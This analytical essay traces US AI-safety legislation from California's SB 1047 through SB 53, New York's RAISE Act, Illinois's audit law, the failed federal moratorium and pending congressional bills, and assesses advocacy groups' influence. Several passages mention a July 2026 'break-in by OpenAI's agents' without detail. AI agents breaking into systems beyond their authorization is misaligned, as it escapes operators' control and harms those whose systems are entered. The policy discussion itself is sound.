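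The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta later opposed it too, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Safety-oriented groups supported the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee also recorded support from labor organizations and many technology companies. In August, Wiener accepted several changes Anthropic had requested and dropped a planned state agency for advanced models. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

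Industry opposition probably contributed to Newsom's veto. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models but imposes much lighter duties, as the industry wanted. Newsom also said that any rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he may have sincerely doubted that the evidence justified a ban on releases.

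### The expert group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. People from both camps took part. Deborah Raji, who had criticized Coefficient Giving's network for its uniform views, helped with the writing and editing. One reviewer came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British nonprofit that Senator Ted Cruz wanted registered as a foreign agent.

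*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in final form in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also favored outside evaluations and legal protection for whistleblowers. The report endorsed no bill, but the sponsors of Wiener's next one, SB 53, built their case on it. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, matched four parts of the bill to four of the report's recommendations.

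SB 1047 had already contained versions of most of those parts, so the experts' main contribution seems to have been judging which of them a cautious governor could accept. The failed bill still had an effect, because without it and its veto there would probably have been no expert group.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments with each new model and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not define a safe model, and each company writes its own plan and can be fined for breaking it.

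The September 2025 analysis lists 48 supporters, including unions, children's advocates, safety-oriented groups and the University of California, and eight opponents, all business groups. Though outnumbered, the opponents won substantial concessions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

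Removing the audits went against the sponsors and also the experts, who had called outside evaluations a key instrument. The sponsors seem to have had little time to respond. In their letter, they still praised the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions, a power that legislators had just deleted.

Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener said the bill put the companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to the California State Senate, and the sponsors called its demands minimal compared with what companies already did. If so, SB 53 changed the companies' behavior less than its passage might suggest. It did make their commitments harder to abandon and allow outsiders to enforce them.

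The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI said the requirement did not apply because tests and internal experts had found that the model could not work on its own for long enough. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the plan did not look ambiguous to him. The dispute shows a drawback of letting companies write the standard they must meet.

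### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and The Midas Project. The company was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, and Encode had supported him. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate critics. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI had in effect demanded "a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization" and others the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, according to Fortune (2025).

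OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had not been fully open about its funding and that serving papers through a sheriff's office was normal. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards, The Decoder reported. Johnston denied receiving money from Musk.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a competitor was paying its critics. A payment from Musk tied to their work against the company would have been evidence that he was secretly directing them, a kind of evidence that critics of Coefficient Giving have never found. But the demand Johnston described went well beyond funding. Answering it takes time that a nonprofit with a handful of staff could spend on legislation, and officials may become less willing to talk to the group. There is no sign that the subpoenas changed SB 53,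 which passed a few weeks later.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Encode also worked on it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, a common arrangement in New York, and they did so in March 2026. *Mondaq's New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the amendments brought the law closer to California's.

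| | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer covered by the main duties | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in revenue |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
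| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York's bill lost its provisions for audits, higher fines and coverage of smaller developers, as California's did. This could reflect industry pressure in both states, or Hochul may have wanted what she called "a unified benchmark" for the two. The explanations overlap, because companies with users everywhere also prefer matching laws. In a statement published in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Bores said that supporters had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". The bill survived, but in a form that its opponents could accept more easily.

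The amendments also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to apply New York's law, with power to write rules and charge developers fees. California's law has no such office. DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

### Who will apply the New York law

Spangler (2026) reported in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who came from Theta Lake, which sells AI security and compliance products. He also teaches compliance at Fordham University. The financial department's existing staff are helping, and the state plans to hire more people, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict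 Guidelines*.

Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that New York has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law. That is slightly more than Congress set aside for the federal AI testing center in 2026. California's Justice Department estimated it would need eight people and about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53. New York's attorney general has announced an AI enforcement unit.

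DIGIT will get technical help from a new center at Binghamton University, which will test advanced models and help review the companies' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The center's interim directors are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. The center will bring together 80 experts from around the state, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026).

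None of these three leaders came to the job from a safety-oriented group or a major AI developer, although Wing worked at Microsoft Research until 2017. But New York has accepted private money. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million for the Binghamton center, and the state university added $25 million, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. People who want to know who funds Horizon's fellows have the same reason to ask who the other donors in Secunda's group are and whether they own shares in companies the center will review. One advantage of their gift over a fellow's salary is that it supports a public institution whose name and purpose companies and voters know.

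### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois passed the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 five days later, according to AnIntent, a blog that cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, with advocates and lawmakers around him. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

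The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. SB 1047 would have required more, because its certificate would have covered the bill's own requirements.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents did not cause the Illinois law, because both chambers voted in May and Pritzker signed the bill 15 days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Illinois legislators had been considering audits since at least the spring of 2025, and the experts in California had mentioned their proposal.

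The two earlier laws probably made Illinois's easier to pass. By 2026, California already required developers to publish safety plans, so an auditor in Illinois would mostly check existing documents. Legislators also gave the companies a year and a half to prepare. Unlike California, Illinois does not list sponsoring organizations, so it is harder to tell whether the advocates at the signing had written the audit provision, persuaded anyone to keep it, or only supported a popular bill.

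### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz then rewrote the moratorium in the Senate to make it a condition for some federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. If the moratorium had passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have become law.

A broad coalition opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and hundreds of state legislators objected. Safety-oriented and civil-society groups, children's advocates, unions and some of Trump's populist supporters campaigned against it. Amodei also wrote against it, while Sacks and much of the technology industry supported it.

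The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because the outcome depended on a few Republican senators. The night before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had backed out of a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years. She feared that even the weaker version would undermine state laws protecting children online and musicians' voices. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium could not pass, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

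Nonprofits helped organize letters and calls, but governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to defend state power, and musicians had an obvious interest in Tennessee's law. There is no documented case of a safety-oriented group changing a senator's vote. The campaign as a whole very likely mattered, since the House had already passed the moratorium and party leaders wanted it, but how much any one group contributed is unknown.

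Supporters of preemption kept trying, but failed to get it into the annual defense bill. Trump then signed the order against state AI laws that Sacks had promoted, in December 2025. The order also told agencies to consider withholding some grants. Governors and lawmakers from both parties objected, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Several of its authors work for a consulting firm whose clients include foundations and nonprofits active in technology policy. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that "an executive order can't block states".

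The next attempt, the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026, would have put a three-year suspension on state laws about how companies develop models and, in return, imposed federal duties, including audits twice a year. Lau and colleagues reported that safety-oriented groups, civil-society groups and unions criticized the preemption. By December, Trahan had rewritten the safety part of the proposal so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

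### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Outside groups seem to have had little part in the voluntary accord that company leaders signed with Trump in September 2026. It probably grew out of talks about safety standards that the White House was holding with the companies by July 1, after a June executive order. The White House shared a draft of the standards with the companies late in July but did not publish it that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the companies could ask for changes to a document that advocates could not read. In December the White House gave the developers until the end of the year to hire outside auditors. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but its attorney general will be able to fine a company that refuses.

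Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none of the major safety bills had become law by early December. Three of them would go much further than the states have. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

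| Bill | Main supporters in Congress | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Reviews by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

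The break-in by OpenAI's agents brought attention to bills that members of Congress and their staff had already prepared. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models the same day. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act. A serious bill takes more than two days to write, and much of the FRONTIER Act came from the draft of June 4.

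Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, although one might have expected him to credit effective altruists' own campaigns and policy staff. However, the effect of Coxon's resignation is hard to separate from the effect of advocacy, because well-known advocates helped spread the news of it.

The ideas in these bills predate the events that made them popular. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. By September 2026, he was proposing "kill switches". The sponsors of SB 1047 may have helped make the idea familiar, but the main changes between the veto and his proposal were in the behavior of AI systems and the public's mood.

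Company leaders' requests for rules also changed the debate. Amodei proposed mandatory testing before the break-in, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and executives' calls for a slower pace came after it. In December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for standards to keep people in control of AI. These statements made it harder for opponents to say that safety rules would ruin the industry. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

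The November election probably explains better than any of this why the leading bills no longer include preemption. Trahan's new version came out the month Democrats won both chambers, which reduced their need to compromise with Obernolte. Republican votes still matter because the president can veto a bill. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, it would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

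### What polls asked about AI rules

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Lau and colleagues. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers that day, so many of the 56% may have had data centers in mind.

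Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The figures match a spring 2025 survey in which Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer of those rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The result shows broad support for regulation, but the question combined data security with safety and did not mention cost, China or any particular law.

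Poll results on AI regulation in California varied greatly with the wording of the question in 2024, and two organizations each paid for a question likely to produce the answer they wanted. A poll for the Center for AI Safety found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that SB 1047 could bring billions of dollars in fines for small start-ups, and found 28% in favor of the bill and 46% against.

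Public support for rules therefore existed before SB 1047 failed and cannot by itself explain why later bills passed. That support may have become more intense. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by the experts who advised Newsom, 48% described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% as optimistic or excited. Three years later, a majority of voters told pollsters that AI or data centers had affected their vote. Legislators respond more readily to a concern when it might lose them an election.

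### Where advocates succeeded

| Case | What advocacy groups did | Result | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sponsored the bill | Vetoed | For the veto: the governor's doubts about the evidence, as well as industry pressure |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Opposed it in a very broad coalition | Removed, 99–1 | State officials defending their own powers |
| SB 53, 2025 | Sponsored the bill | Law, without audits | The expert group, and duties close to existing practice |
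| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Worked on and promoted the bill | Law, without audits | A governor who wanted to match California |
| SB 315, 2026 | Supported the bill | Law, with audits from 2028 | Earlier state laws that had reduced the added cost |
| White House accord, 2026 | Little visible role | Voluntary commitments | Talks between the companies and the White House |
| Federal safety bills, 2026 | Promoted similar ideas for years | None enacted | For the new interest: the July break-in and the election |

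Advocates won their clearest victory by defeating the moratorium on state AI laws. Their opponents also won theirs by blocking legislation, stopping SB 1047 and so far seeing every major federal safety bill stall. In American legislatures, it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. The moratorium's opponents widely agreed on keeping state laws, but many of them, including some of the Republican governors, would not have agreed on what those laws should contain.

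Nonprofits' own influence is easiest to document when they supply the text of a bill. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both California bills, and legislators in two other states then built on the result. This influence depended on a legislator who already wanted to act and, in California, on a group of experts the governor had chosen. The sponsors could not control the final version. Legislators removed audit requirements twice before a third state adopted them.

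Binding duties became law only when they were close to what the leading companies had already promised. At least one major developer supported SB 53, and the governors of California and New York signed only after securing lighter terms. None of the three state laws requires official approval before a company releases a model. Advocates have sought that kind of approval power since at least 2023, and the government used export controls to similar effect against Anthropic in June 2026 without a new law. To get such power from Congress before 2029, advocates will probably need Republicans who worry about AI to vote against a president of their own party.
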